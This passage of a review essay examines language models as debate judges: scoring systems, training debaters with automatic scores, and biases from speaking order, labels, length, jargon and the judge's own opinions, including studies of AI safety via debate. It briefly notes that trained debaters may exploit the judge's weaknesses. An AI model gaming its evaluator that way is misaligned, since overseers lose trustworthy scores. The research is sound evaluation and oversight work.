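Checking the logic is closer to an adjudicator's job, since adjudicators ask whether a conclusion follows. But debaters rarely state every premise. A speaker who says that a higher minimum wage will help the poor, because many of them earn it, is assuming that employers won't cut too many jobs. If the model adds this premise when it translates the argument into logic, it completes the speaker's case for them. If it doesn't, the argument fails the check, as would many ordinary arguments that a reasonable voter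 accepts. An adjudicator treats the missing premise as a weakness whose seriousness depends on whether the other side pointed it out.

The checks are more useful for finding out which side is right, or for telling debaters afterwards which of their claims were false. An organiser could give the results to the debaters without using them in the verdict. The checks could also help when the teams dispute a fact, although even then the adjudicator is supposed to decide which team gave better reasons to believe its version.

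### Using the scores to train debaters

Wang and colleagues built InspireScore partly to train other models to debate. Their training method, InspireDebate, begins with fine-tuning on examples from GPT-4o that include the reasoning behind each argument. The model then debates many topics, and InspireScore scores its responses. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of these responses to train the model, making the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. During debates, the model can search the web for evidence.

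Training raised the average InspireScore of four small open models from 0.49 to 0.76. Human raters' average scores rose about as much, from 0.49 to 0.77, so the models weren't merely learning to score well with the automatic judge. But the judge scored all four trained models 0.04 to 0.06 higher than people did on the average of facts and logic, whereas before training it had scored three of the four slightly lower. This gap is small, but it's the kind one would expect when models learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

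### Marking each turn for teaching

A teacher may find the notes on each speech more useful than the verdict. *PolyDebate*, by Yin, Kuan and colleagues (2026), is a game for practising English debate against an AI opponent. Each debate has four stages: a constructive speech, cross-examination, a rebuttal and a closing speech. Before each stage, the learner gets a card naming a technique to use, such as an appeal to emotion. After each turn, a model scores the learner on a rubric adapted from a university English course, and the game turns the score into coins.

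| Category | Weight | What the model looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 30% | The argument, and how well it targets the opponent |
| Persuasiveness | 30% | The transcript, and non-verbal delivery on video |
| Clarity | 25% | The transcript, with pronunciation and fluency from the audio |
| Appropriacy | 15% | Audience appeal and whether the delivery suits the occasion |

The model that marks each turn also receives the stage of the debate, the motion, the technique card and what the opponent said. After the last turn, another evaluator takes the whole debate history and the marks, gives an overall rating, and describes strengths and weaknesses, with advice.

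PolyDebate decides the winner by total coins, which makes it a poor model of adjudication. Answering the opponent is only part of one category, so a learner could win with fluent speeches that don't refute the opponent's best argument. This may not matter much for someone practising English, since Yin and colleagues want the coins to show progress and keep the learner playing.

Yin and colleagues tested the feedback on 100 samples of speech with audio and video, using GPT-5.4 mini. The full judge covered 99% of the rubric, by weight, against 47% for a generic judge, which is unsurprising because the generic judge was not given the rubric. The full judge was also better at finding the labeled weaknesses in the samples, but by a smaller margin, with an F1 score of 85.9 against 80.6. Without the video and audio evidence, its score fell to 32.2, far below the generic judge's. Yin and colleagues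 take this as proof that each part of the system contributes, but it could also mean that the full prompt works badly when something it expects is missing.

Ten students tried the system and rated it positively. Yin and colleagues didn't compare its winners with the decisions of human adjudicators.

In the Japanese project described in *LLM as a Debate Judge*, Ozaki, Ichino and colleagues worked with experienced debaters to design criteria for several cooperating model judges, which write feedback for the affirmative side. The models' feedback scored higher than experts' feedback on some points, such as sorting out the issues in the debate. Explaining the issues well doesn't guarantee the right verdict, but it's a large part of what adjudicators do for learners.

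The debate service debate.club has an AI adjudicator that evaluates a transcript after the speeches. According to its *How the AI Evaluation Works*, the adjudicator gives a speaker score from 50 to 100 and separate scores from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, and the two kinds of score measure different things. The speaker score is therefore not treated as merely the sum of the others.

### One call or several

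Debatrix's clearest gain came from judging each dimension separately, but later systems often judge several dimensions together. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* describes a model that scores a reply on four measures in a single call to reduce the number of requests, even though the contest asked for each measure through a separate web address. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses one prompt to score one side of a whole Public Forum debate on six categories, including evidence, responsiveness and conduct. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning, then gives each category 1 to 5 points, for a total out of 30.

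Judging all dimensions in one call costs less, but the first judgement can influence the rest. A model that has just praised a side's evidence may rate its conduct higher too. Separate calls prevent this, at least until a final prompt merges their results. But the evidence that they improve verdicts on whole debates comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered without hidden reasoning. A newer model that reasons before answering may consider each dimension in turn without separate prompts, and nobody seems to have tested whether separate prompts still help such a model.

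## Testing for bias from speaking order, answer position and labels

A model judge can name the right winner because of a bias. In the debate.org debates that Liu and colleagues drew on, Con spoke last about 78% of the time and won between 55% and 63% of the debates, depending on the number of rounds. Their standard question also named Con second. A judge that favours the last speaker or the second answer will therefore look fairly accurate on debates like these.

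Researchers often use "position bias" for several effects that need different tests:

| Effect | What the researcher changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-position bias | The order in which the question names the two sides | The speeches and the labels |
| Label bias | Which symbol stands for which side | The speeches and the naming order |
| Last-speaker bias | Nothing in the prompt, only which debates to compare | The prompt |

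The third test needs a balanced set of debates, such as Liu and colleagues' sample of 1,300, which has equal numbers of four kinds: Pro spoke last and won, Pro spoke last and lost, Con spoke last and won, and Con spoke last and lost. Each kind has 125 debates with three rounds, 125 with four and 75 with five. Because the last speaker won exactly half of the debates, a judge whose mistakes are unrelated to speaking order should name the last speaker as the winner about half the time, however many mistakes it makes.

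### Naming order and labels

Liu and colleagues tested naming order by first always naming Pro before Con in the question, then randomizing the order for each debate. They tested labels by swapping the two symbols while keeping the naming order random. The table gives the net number of verdicts, out of about 1,300, that moved to Con with each change. A negative number means a net move to Pro.

| Labels for Pro and Con | Con always named second, GPT-3.5 | Con always named second, GPT-4 | Con given the second label, GPT-3.5 | Con given the second label, GPT-4 |
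|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 61 | 48 | 119 | 32 |
| P, C | 189 | 30 | −67 | 128 |
| 1, −1 | 86 | 30 | 523 | 155 |
| Pro, Con | 45 | 52 | 151 | 575 |

Both models favoured the side named second, whatever the labels. This preference is stronger than it appears in the results, because a random order already names Con second in about half the debates. Only the other 650 or so prompts changed, so moving Con from first to second shifted the results towards Con by about 7 to 29 percentage points with GPT-3.5 and 5 to 8 with GPT-4. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work had found that GPT-4 preferred the first answer.

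Labels could matter far more. Calling Con "−1" instead of "1" changed 523 of GPT-3.5's verdicts, or 40% of the sample. Both models also favoured B over A. GPT-3.5 showed almost no preference when the labels were M and N, so Liu and colleagues think the bias comes from how people use A and B rather than from their being adjacent in the alphabet.

GPT-4's largest preference was for the word "Con". When the labels "Pro" and "Con" were exchanged, 581 of its verdicts flipped because it answered "Con" both times, whichever side the word stood for. Only 6 flipped the other way. Liu and colleagues suspect that the exchange confused the models, because the speeches for the motion then appear under the name Con. But if GPT-4 had ignored the labels and answered "Pro" whenever the supporters of the motion debated better, its verdicts would have flipped often in both directions. GPT-3.5's verdicts flipped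 298 times one way and 147 the other, which looks more like a mixture of preference and confusion.

Label and answer-position bias can add up. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 52 debates from IQ2, the series of public debates, and Con had won half of them:

| Con's label | Con's place in the question | Debates GPT-4 gave to Con |
|---|---|---|
| B | Second | 94% |
| B | First | 35% |
| A | Second | 35% |
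| A | First | 4% |

GPT-4 changed its verdict between the first row and the last in at least 47 of the 52 debates, although the speeches stayed the same. With the first prompt, it named Con the winner in 49 debates when Con had won 26, so it matched the audience in at most 29 (56%). The same label swap changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on debate.org. IQ2 transcripts are more than ten times as long as debate.org debates, and a model may rely on the prompt when it can't follow a long debate, but nobody has tested this explanation.

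### Biases that cancel out

One bias can hide another. In Liu and colleagues' unbalanced sample of 1,500 debates, Con won about 60%. With Con as B and a random naming order, GPT-3.5 picked Con as the winner in 59% of debates, which looks almost perfect. With Con as A, it picked Con in 49%. The average is 54%, so GPT-3.5 leaned towards Pro by about six points, and its preference for B happened to offset most of that lean when Con was B.

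The same calculation gives a lean towards Pro of about three points with the labels 1 and −1, and nine with "Pro" and "Con". The published counts for P and C are unusable here because they add up to more than 1,500 debates. The real lean towards Pro is probably larger, because Con usually spoke last in this sample and GPT-3.5 favours the last speaker, which should have pushed it towards Con.

Liu and colleagues checked the lean on the balanced sample by randomising the labels and the naming order. GPT-3.5 still chose Pro too often, while GPT-4 leaned towards Con. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 has something like a confirmation bias and tends to agree with the topic of the debate. That is possible, but the model would have had to infer the topic, since their prompt leaves out the motion. Stating the motion in the prompt, once as written and once in the negative, would test the idea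 without changing the speeches.

Label bias may also explain GPT-3.5's accuracy of 37.7% when asked for the loser, because the model named Con, labelled B, in more than nine debates out of ten. Liu and colleagues attribute the result instead to the question's negative wording. Swapping the labels would help to decide between these explanations. If GPT-3.5 was just answering "B", its accuracy would rise to about 60% once B stood for Pro, because Pro lost about that share of the debates in the unbalanced sample.

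### Favouring the last speaker

On the balanced sample, with the labels A and B, GPT-3.5 gave usable verdicts on 642 debates that Pro closed and 642 that Con closed. It chose Pro in 389 of the first group (61%) and Con in 427 of the second (67%), where about half would have been right each time. Altogether it chose the last speaker in 816 of 1,284 debates, or 63.6%. The result hardly depends on the labels:

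| Labels for Pro and Con | GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker | GPT-4 chose the last speaker |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 63.6% | 55.0% |
| P, C | 66.9% | 53.7% |
| 1, −1 | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| Pro, Con | 63.9% | 53.2% |

(Liu and colleagues label GPT-4's last row "1/-1" a second time, but it is almost certainly the Pro and Con row.)

GPT-4's bias was much smaller, though still statistically significant for every pair of labels. A bias as large as GPT-3.5's limits accuracy, because a judge that picks the last speaker as the winner 63.6% of the time, when the last speaker won half the debates, must be wrong in at least 13.6% of them.

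Liu and colleagues also report that GPT-4 chose the last speaker in 30 of 52 IQ2 debates (58%). With so few debates, an unbiased judge would often be this far from half by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias as small as GPT-4's on debate.org, a test needs about 800 to 2,000 balanced debates, depending on the labels.

The best-known example of a preference for late speakers comes from British Parliamentary debating. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 22 debates three times each, and counted how often it named each team:

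| Judge | OG | OO | CG | CO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 0 | 0 | 10 | 56 |
| Debatrix, on GPT-3.5 | 13 | 21 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5, rereading full speeches (44 completed) | 17 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Expected from the panels' verdicts | 12 | 30 | 13.5 | 10.5 |

The last row gives the average result for a perfect judge that picks at random when there are two winners. GPT-4 never named an opening team as a winner, although opening teams took 24 of the 38 winning places. It named CO, whose whip gives the last speech, in 85% of its verdicts, even though CO won least often.

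Liang and colleagues conjecture that when all the teams are about equally strong, a model prefers the last speaker, who can refute the others without being refuted. The order of GPT-4's preferences fits this, since CO speaks last and CG second-to-last. But CO is also last in the usual list of team names, and if the prompt lists the teams in that order, answer-position bias would produce much the same counts. The easiest way to check would have been to list the names in another order, but Liang and colleagues don't report such a test. GPT-3.5 leaned slightly towards the opening teams when it reread the full speeches, so a long debate doesn't make every model favour the teams that speak later.

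### Why speaking order is harder to correct

Unlike swapping two names in a question, swapping two speeches changes the debate, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the speech it answers. If the debaters held the debate again in the opposite order, they would give different speeches. *When Order Matters* (2026) makes this point about language models that answer a question by taking turns debating it. Each answer becomes part of what the next model reads, so the speaking order changes the arguments as well as their arrangement.

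The last speaker also has a real advantage, because nobody can answer their final arguments and WUDC lets adjudicators adjust for this only as a last resort. Some of a judge's preference for the last speaker may therefore be good judging, but the tests above can't measure how much.

Human verdicts may share this bias. If the figures for debate.org describe roughly the same debates, the last speaker won 67.5% of them, Con spoke last in 78%, and Con won at most 63%. Pro must then have won about 60% or more of the debates in which it spoke last. So Con's success on the site seems to come largely from speaking last, and less from opposing the motion. Perhaps the last speakers debated better because they could answer everything, or perhaps voters favoured what they had read most recently.

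The balanced sample can only show whether a judge favours the last speaker more or less than the audience did. If voters give the last speaker a small undeserved bonus, some of the debates that the last speaker won should have gone to the other side. A judge free of this bias would then choose the last speaker less than half the time on the balanced sample, and a judge that chose the last speaker exactly half the time would share the voters' bias. GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker 63.6% of the time, so it favours the last word more than the audience did. GPT-4, at 53% to 55%, favours it only slightly more than the audience did.

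People don't always favour the last speaker. Human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A researcher who corrects a model on the assumption that people favour the last speaker may be correcting in the wrong direction.

### Order tests on newer models

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have run all three tests on a 2026 model judging whole debates between people, though the closest experiments cover parts of the problem.

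Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge debates between four stronger models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The debates covered 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and each debater spoke three times for up to about 200 words. Each pair of models met in 290 debates in which the second debater could read the first one's latest speech before replying. A judge that ignored the order would have chosen the second debater in about 145 of these, and a count above 161 would be unlikely by chance. The second debater did far better than chance in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

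Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge favours the second debater, but their design allows another explanation. The first debater chose which position to defend after reading a description of the judge. The researchers wrote this description to conflict with the model's own views, and the models often changed position to suit it. But the judge never received the description and was told to be objective, so some first debaters may have given away the side that was easier to defend. Haiku judged the same position the winner in about 86% of the debates on any one question, so the position seems to have mattered a great deal. Having the second debater choose the position in half the debates would separate the two explanations.

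In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, another 2025 test, Opposition won 43 of 60 debates (71.7%), even though neither side saw the other's speech from the same round before writing its own. Ten models debated six policy motions. Six judges, two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model, decided every debate, and they were unanimous in only 23.

Opposition had no extra chance to reply here, but its speech still came after Proposition's in every round of the transcript. The debaters' prompt warned that judges would discount late answers to early arguments, but the judges' prompt didn't include this rule. The judges may have favoured the text that came last or favoured opposing the motion, or the motions may have been easier to oppose. The last explanation is quite plausible because there were only six motions. This is one of the few cases where a researcher could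 have reversed the speeches within each round without breaking any replies, with one more run of the judges.

Answer-position bias is smaller in many recent models, but it has not disappeared. Norman and colleagues showed 21 models pairs of short answers in both orders, and measured how far each model's choices of the first answer were from 50%:

| Model | Distance from an even split, in percentage points |
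|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |

A newer or larger model isn't always less biased, as GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-4o-mini. The measure doesn't show which position a model prefers. It can also miss judges that often change their verdicts, if they switch to the first answer about as often as to the second. If the calculation counts ties, a fair judge that calls 10% of pairs a tie would appear biased by five points. The smaller differences in the table therefore mean little.

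The same model can show different amounts of bias in different tests. Yagubyan (2026) found in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions, 22 points away from an even split, compared with 4.7 points in Norman and colleagues' test. A model may need testing again with each new prompt and type of text.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), the closest experiment to a debate that year, models decided court cases after reading arguments for both parties. Eight of the judge models showed a significant position bias when the order of the parties was reversed. Reversing the order also changed individual decisions by models that did not consistently favor either position, so a model can look fair on average even when order decides some of its cases. The arguments moved along with the parties' names, so the experiment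 measured the combined effect of answer position and reading order.

Reasoning may slightly reduce the effect of an argument's position in the debate. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* found that how well models ranked a debate's arguments varied with whether the arguments came early or late, perhaps because more context surrounds the later ones. Giving the models worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference.

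### What the remedies cost

**Swapping and averaging** deals with answer position and labels. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) has a model judge read two debaters' arguments in both orders and reports the average score. Suppose a judge would give Pro 7 and Con 6, but adds a point to whichever side comes second. With Pro first, both sides score 7. With Con first, Pro scores 8 and Con scores 6. The averages are 7.5 and 6.5, so Pro wins by one point, as it would have without the bias.

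This works only if the bonus is about the same both times, and it works better with scores than with verdicts alone. If the judge may answer only "Pro" or "Con", a split between the two orders means either that the debate was close or that the prompt decided it, and the organiser has no winner. GPT-4 would have given split verdicts on at least 47 of the 52 IQ2 debates if the swap had exchanged both the labels and the naming order.

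Swapping speaking order, answer position and labels separately takes four calls per debate instead of one. Four calls are also enough to put each team in a British Parliamentary debate once in each place on the list, though not to test every possible order. Neutral labels require no extra calls. Using M and N removed most of GPT-3.5's label bias, but a new model could prefer one of them to the other.

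Randomizing the naming order also requires no extra computation, and it removes the bias from an average over many debates. It's less suitable for a tournament, because one debater's good luck doesn't make up for another's loss from an unlucky order.

Swap tests also need a comparison with plain repetition, because a verdict can change even when nothing is swapped. Yagubyan found that the judges changed their preference between two answers 13.6% of the time when they ran again. A researcher should therefore also run the original prompt at least twice. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), a system in which models debate whether a news item is false, changes speaking order and side labels separately. It counts a shift of up to 5 points on a 35-point scale as strong consistency, though a shift that small could still change the winner of a close debate.

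**Balanced samples** measure last-speaker bias but do not correct it in any particular debate. They also waste data, because each of the four kinds of debate is limited to the number in the rarest kind. IQ2 has 108 debates, but Con spoke last and won in only 13, so Liu and colleagues could use 52. In principle, an organiser could measure the average bonus a model gives the last speaker in a balanced sample and subtract it from later scores. The correction would be specific to the model, prompt and debate format, and it would preserve any preference the human judges had for the last speaker.

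**Mirrored debates** work for comparing debaters. Suppose Ana supports a motion and Ben opposes it and speaks last. They debate the motion again with the sides swapped, so Ana speaks last. A judge that favours the last speaker helps each of them once. Carro and colleagues score each pair of debates as 1 for a debater who wins both, 0.5 for a split and 0 for one who loses both.

Mirrored pairs require twice as many debates, and a split result can mean that the debaters are equal, that one side of the motion is easier to argue, or that the judge is influenced by the speaking order. Separating the last two explanations takes four debates, with each debater arguing each side in each speaking order. Language models can do this easily, but it is less fair with people because each has heard the other's case by the second debate. A debate that has already taken place, such as a recorded final, has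 no mirrored version to judge.

**Simultaneous speeches** do the most to remove the effect of speaking order. If both debaters write each round without seeing the other's speech for that round, neither gets the last reply, and the judge can read the round in either order. Carro and colleagues also ran debates this way, which took 24 verdicts per question instead of 12. The debaters clash less, though, because neither can answer the other's final speech. British Parliamentary teams and debate.org users also don't debate this way.

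## Testing for bias from length, style and the judge's own opinions

Bias from length or style is harder to test for than bias from the order of names in a prompt, which a researcher can change without changing the debate. Length and style are part of the speeches, and a judge can have good reasons to respond to them. A longer speech may explain its arguments better, and a technical term may be more precise. To show a bias, the researcher has to change the length or wording while keeping the arguments the same. The effect of a judge's own opinion of the motion is also hard to isolate, because the side it agrees with may have debated better.

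### How length enters a debate

Time limits restrict how much debate speeches can differ in length. In seven minutes, a British Parliamentary speaker who talks at 200 words a minute says 1,400 words and one who talks at 150 says 1,050, so the faster speaker's transcript is a third longer. Under WUDC's norms, the extra words should help only if they make the case stronger.

Online debates have no time limit, and even if a site caps the length of a post, one debater can write far more than the other. The longer side may often deserve to win, because a debater who takes more trouble will probably answer more points. A model that simply favours long text would then agree with the voters for a poor reason, much like one that favours the last speaker. Researchers can check for this by adding another guessing baseline that always picks the side with more words.

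### Khan and colleagues' analysis of their judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes one of the early analyses of bias in models that judge debates. In its experiments, two language models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The judge, which hadn't read the story, had to pick the right answer rather than the better debater. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text.

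To test the effect of length, they ran a tournament on 291 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The six debaters were versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. They converted the results to Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings rose with the word count.

Khan and colleagues conclude that judges favour longer arguments even when they are worse, but their tournament doesn't show this. A 300-word argument has room for more quotations, which were the best evidence available to a judge who couldn't read the story. It was still reasonable to worry about length. When a model criticised and revised its own arguments, they became much longer and won more often, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the revisions had improved them.

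They also had each transcript judged twice, swapping the two answers and all the arguments between positions A and B. The judges' accuracy changed, most for GPT-3.5-Turbo. It changed about as much for GPT-4-Turbo as for human judges. They report that in 25% of cases GPT-4-Turbo was over 98% confident even though it had reversed its verdict, which probably means 25% of the reversals. An organiser who sent only the low-confidence debates to a human panel would miss these.

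The judges also sometimes accepted quotations that the program had marked as unverified, despite instructions in the prompt not to. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly when a debate went beyond two rounds, but GPT-4-Turbo's did not.

All of these judges date from 2023, and newer ones vary. The 2026 audit of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues found very little preference for longer answers, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a clear preference in three of its five judges. It tested them on pairs where the longer answer had been expanded without being improved, and on pairs where the shorter answer was a cut-off version of a complete one.

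| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer (0 = none) | Chose the complete answer over the cut-off one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.44 | 88% |
| Pro (presumably Gemini Pro) | +0.40 | 100% |
| Flash (presumably Gemini Flash) | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude | −0.12 | 96% |

All four judges detected missing content, but three still favored padded answers. A test with only cut-off answers would not have revealed this bias. The actual test used answers to questions, and nobody seems to have repeated it on whole debates.

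Length can also make a model's judgements less reliable without favouring a side. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, models given plain instructions ranked the shortest quarter of a debate's arguments most accurately and did worse on longer ones, though accuracy recovered slightly in the longest quarter. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced these differences in accuracy.

### Controlling for length

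**Word limits** work when the researcher controls the debaters. Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words per argument and rejected anything under 70 or over 150, because Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than asked. If too few drafts passed, they truncated the long ones. These limits still let one side write more than twice as much as the other.

A researcher can make **equal-length versions** of debates that have already taken place. The simplest way is to cut off the ends of the longer side's speeches, but this often removes the summary or a reply. Having a model condense the speeches preserves more of the case, but may also remove weak passages and make the side that rambled look better than it was. If the verdict changes, the researcher has to read both versions to find out why.

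**Padding one side** tests the judge most directly. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt for this, which asks a model to lengthen an answer with relevant but redundant sentences and to add no new information. For a debate, the steps would be:

1. Pad all of Pro's speeches and leave Con's alone.
2. Make a second version with Con's speeches padded and Pro's left alone.
3. Have a person check that the padding contains no new argument, example or reply.
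4. Judge both versions, with repeat runs of the original for comparison.

If the judge gives Pro a share p₁ of the debates when Pro's speeches are padded and p₂ when Con's are, the effect of padding is

Δ = (p₁ − p₂) / 2

If Pro wins 56% of the debates with its own speeches padded and 48% with Con's padded, padding is worth four percentage points, half the difference. A general preference for Pro would raise both shares equally and cancel out. A judge that penalizes repetition would have a negative Δ, which wouldn't be a fault.

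Even a small preference for length can decide a close debate. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge recorded spoken answers, using pairs that people had rated equally good. Every model significantly preferred the longer answer. This bias hardly changed the chatbots' overall ranking, because only about 20% of the pairs were ties and the bias didn't favour any particular chatbot. But in a knockout round, where good teams often finish close together, a single wrong verdict eliminates a team.

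### Jargon, fallacies and anchoring

A debater can also gain an unfair advantage through style, for example by using technical terms that impress the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, from October 2026, measures such effects on human judges.

The Brown University researchers built 68 dialogues from four detective stories with known culprits. In each dialogue, one language model accuses the real culprit and another accuses an innocent suspect. Each model gives an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. Every story has one ordinary dialogue and 16 manipulated ones, which cover two versions of each of four manipulations, applied to each side in turn. The researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's argument and rebuttal, so the opponent's speeches stayed the same.

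They recruited 400 people online and kept the answers of 369, leaving out those who failed a check on the story or read too fast. Each person read one dialogue and chose the suspect they thought was guilty, with a bonus if they were right.

| Manipulation | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards it, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept measuring later evidence against one early reason | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
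| Fallacies | Argued badly in a known way, such as a straw man or a false choice | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Put ordinary facts into legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | Added a second reason, with its own facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The researchers calculated the shift with a formula much like the one for padding above. With a shift of 8.6 points, a side with an otherwise even chance would win about 59% of the time when it used the manipulation and 41% when its opponent did.

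Only the combined result is statistically significant. The researchers planned for about 80 readers per manipulation, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. They found no evidence that the four effects differ.

Some of these effects aren't clearly bias. The side with extra length gave two reasons where its opponent gave one, and a fair judge may find two reasons more convincing. Returning to one's strongest point is also good debating. Jargon and fallacies are better examples of what a judge should resist, and they had the smallest estimated effects.

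The researchers also asked people whether they had noticed a bias. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers suggest that noticing a manipulation may lead people to discount it. But they asked after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

### Why the study can't measure bias in models

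Before showing the dialogues to people, the researchers gave them to six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept a manipulated dialogue only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away from it. They regenerated each of the others until it passed.

The researchers threw out every dialogue in which the verdict moved away from the manipulated side. This rule would make even a random judge look biased, because its verdicts would change in both directions but only the changes towards the manipulated side would be left.

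The high rate of changed verdicts in the final set is therefore weak evidence of how easily manipulation sways the models. In 192 cases the manipulation favoured the side that a model had originally rejected, and the model changed its verdict in 97 of them. GPT-5.4 did so in 23 of 32 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 4 of 32. The same selection rule applied to all six models, so Gemini was probably steadier than GPT-5.4 on these stories, but there were only four stories and each verdict came from a single run. An unbiased test would have to use every manipulated dialogue, including those that changed nobody's verdict.

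The human results don't have this problem, since the researchers didn't use people's verdicts to choose the dialogues. The effect on people could still be larger than usual, because they selected wording that worked on models, and the same wording may work on people.

The study shows that human verdicts are an imperfect standard for testing models. If jargon sways a website's voters, a model with the same bias will agree with them more often and seem a better judge. The participants were members of the public, and trained adjudicators may not be as easy to influence, but many of the reference verdicts available for debates also come from the public.

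### Leaving opinions aside

A model judge, like an adjudicator, should set aside its views of the motion. It is hard to check whether a model does so, because it doesn't always show those views. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, five models often gave neutral answers to questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They took sides much more often when they judged two opposing answers or a debate. When judging debates, they tended to keep their initial stance regardless of which models were debating.

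Carro and colleagues studied debaters' opinions, but their results also bear on the opinions of their judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To choose their 145 questions, they asked each of the four debating models 300 questions, five times each, and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then paraphrased the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both positions on each question.

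All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against that model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. It was not told what those beliefs were. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs takes more effort, as lying does for people, and so produces more elaborate arguments.

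Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. Models trained in similar ways probably agree about many moral dilemmas, so a debater defending its own view may often have been defending Haiku's too. Haiku was about as consistent here as in the debates where the sides took turns. On a typical question, 84.5% of its 24 verdicts went to the same position, compared with about 58% expected from coin tosses.

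Carro and colleagues also think the judge's beliefs mattered a good deal, but they didn't measure them. Haiku could also have been consistent because one position was easier to defend, especially as dropping the questions on which a model wavered probably removed many of the evenly balanced ones.

### How people and models change their minds

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), by many of the same researchers, measured the judges' beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds of up to 100 words. Each judge picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

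The study had 507 human participants across five versions of the experiment. The table compares the participants who read a debate alone with models that were given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
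| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. The title is a little unfair to the larger models, which were right at least 85% of the time before the debate and had much less to correct. The human result is also weaker than it sounds, because the percentages fit 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing. The debates may have weakened people's mistaken beliefs without reliably leading them to the truth.

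People did better when the researchers combined their answers. When the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the accuracy of groups rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Copies of one model gained nothing from discussing a debate with each other. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%.

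The researchers also assigned the models beliefs about the subject, some true and some false. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. If real opinions had this much influence, a model would be useless as a judge of any motion it had an opinion on. But some of the models may have been following the instruction to rely on the assigned belief.

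A model can also be too easy to persuade. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B judge claims about Covid and the climate after hearing either one adviser or a debate. Both became much less accurate when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer. Debate made them harder to mislead, especially Qwen.

### A test for the judge's own opinion

None of these experiments asked a model who debated better, so they can't show whether its opinions affect its adjudication. A direct test would first ask for the model's view of the motion and then see whether its verdicts follow that view:

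1. Ask the model whether it agrees with the motion, without showing it any debate. Ask several times, with the motion paraphrased and also stated in the negative, and allow "no view" as an answer. Asking in the negative separates a real opinion from a habit of favouring Pro, which GPT-3.5 seemed to have.
2. Set aside the motions on which its answers are inconsistent.
3. Start a new conversation, so that the model isn't trying to be consistent with something it has just written, and ask who won the debate. Average over naming orders and labels.
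4. Split the debates into those that the human judges gave to the side the model agrees with and those they gave to the other side. Compare the model's accuracy in the two groups.

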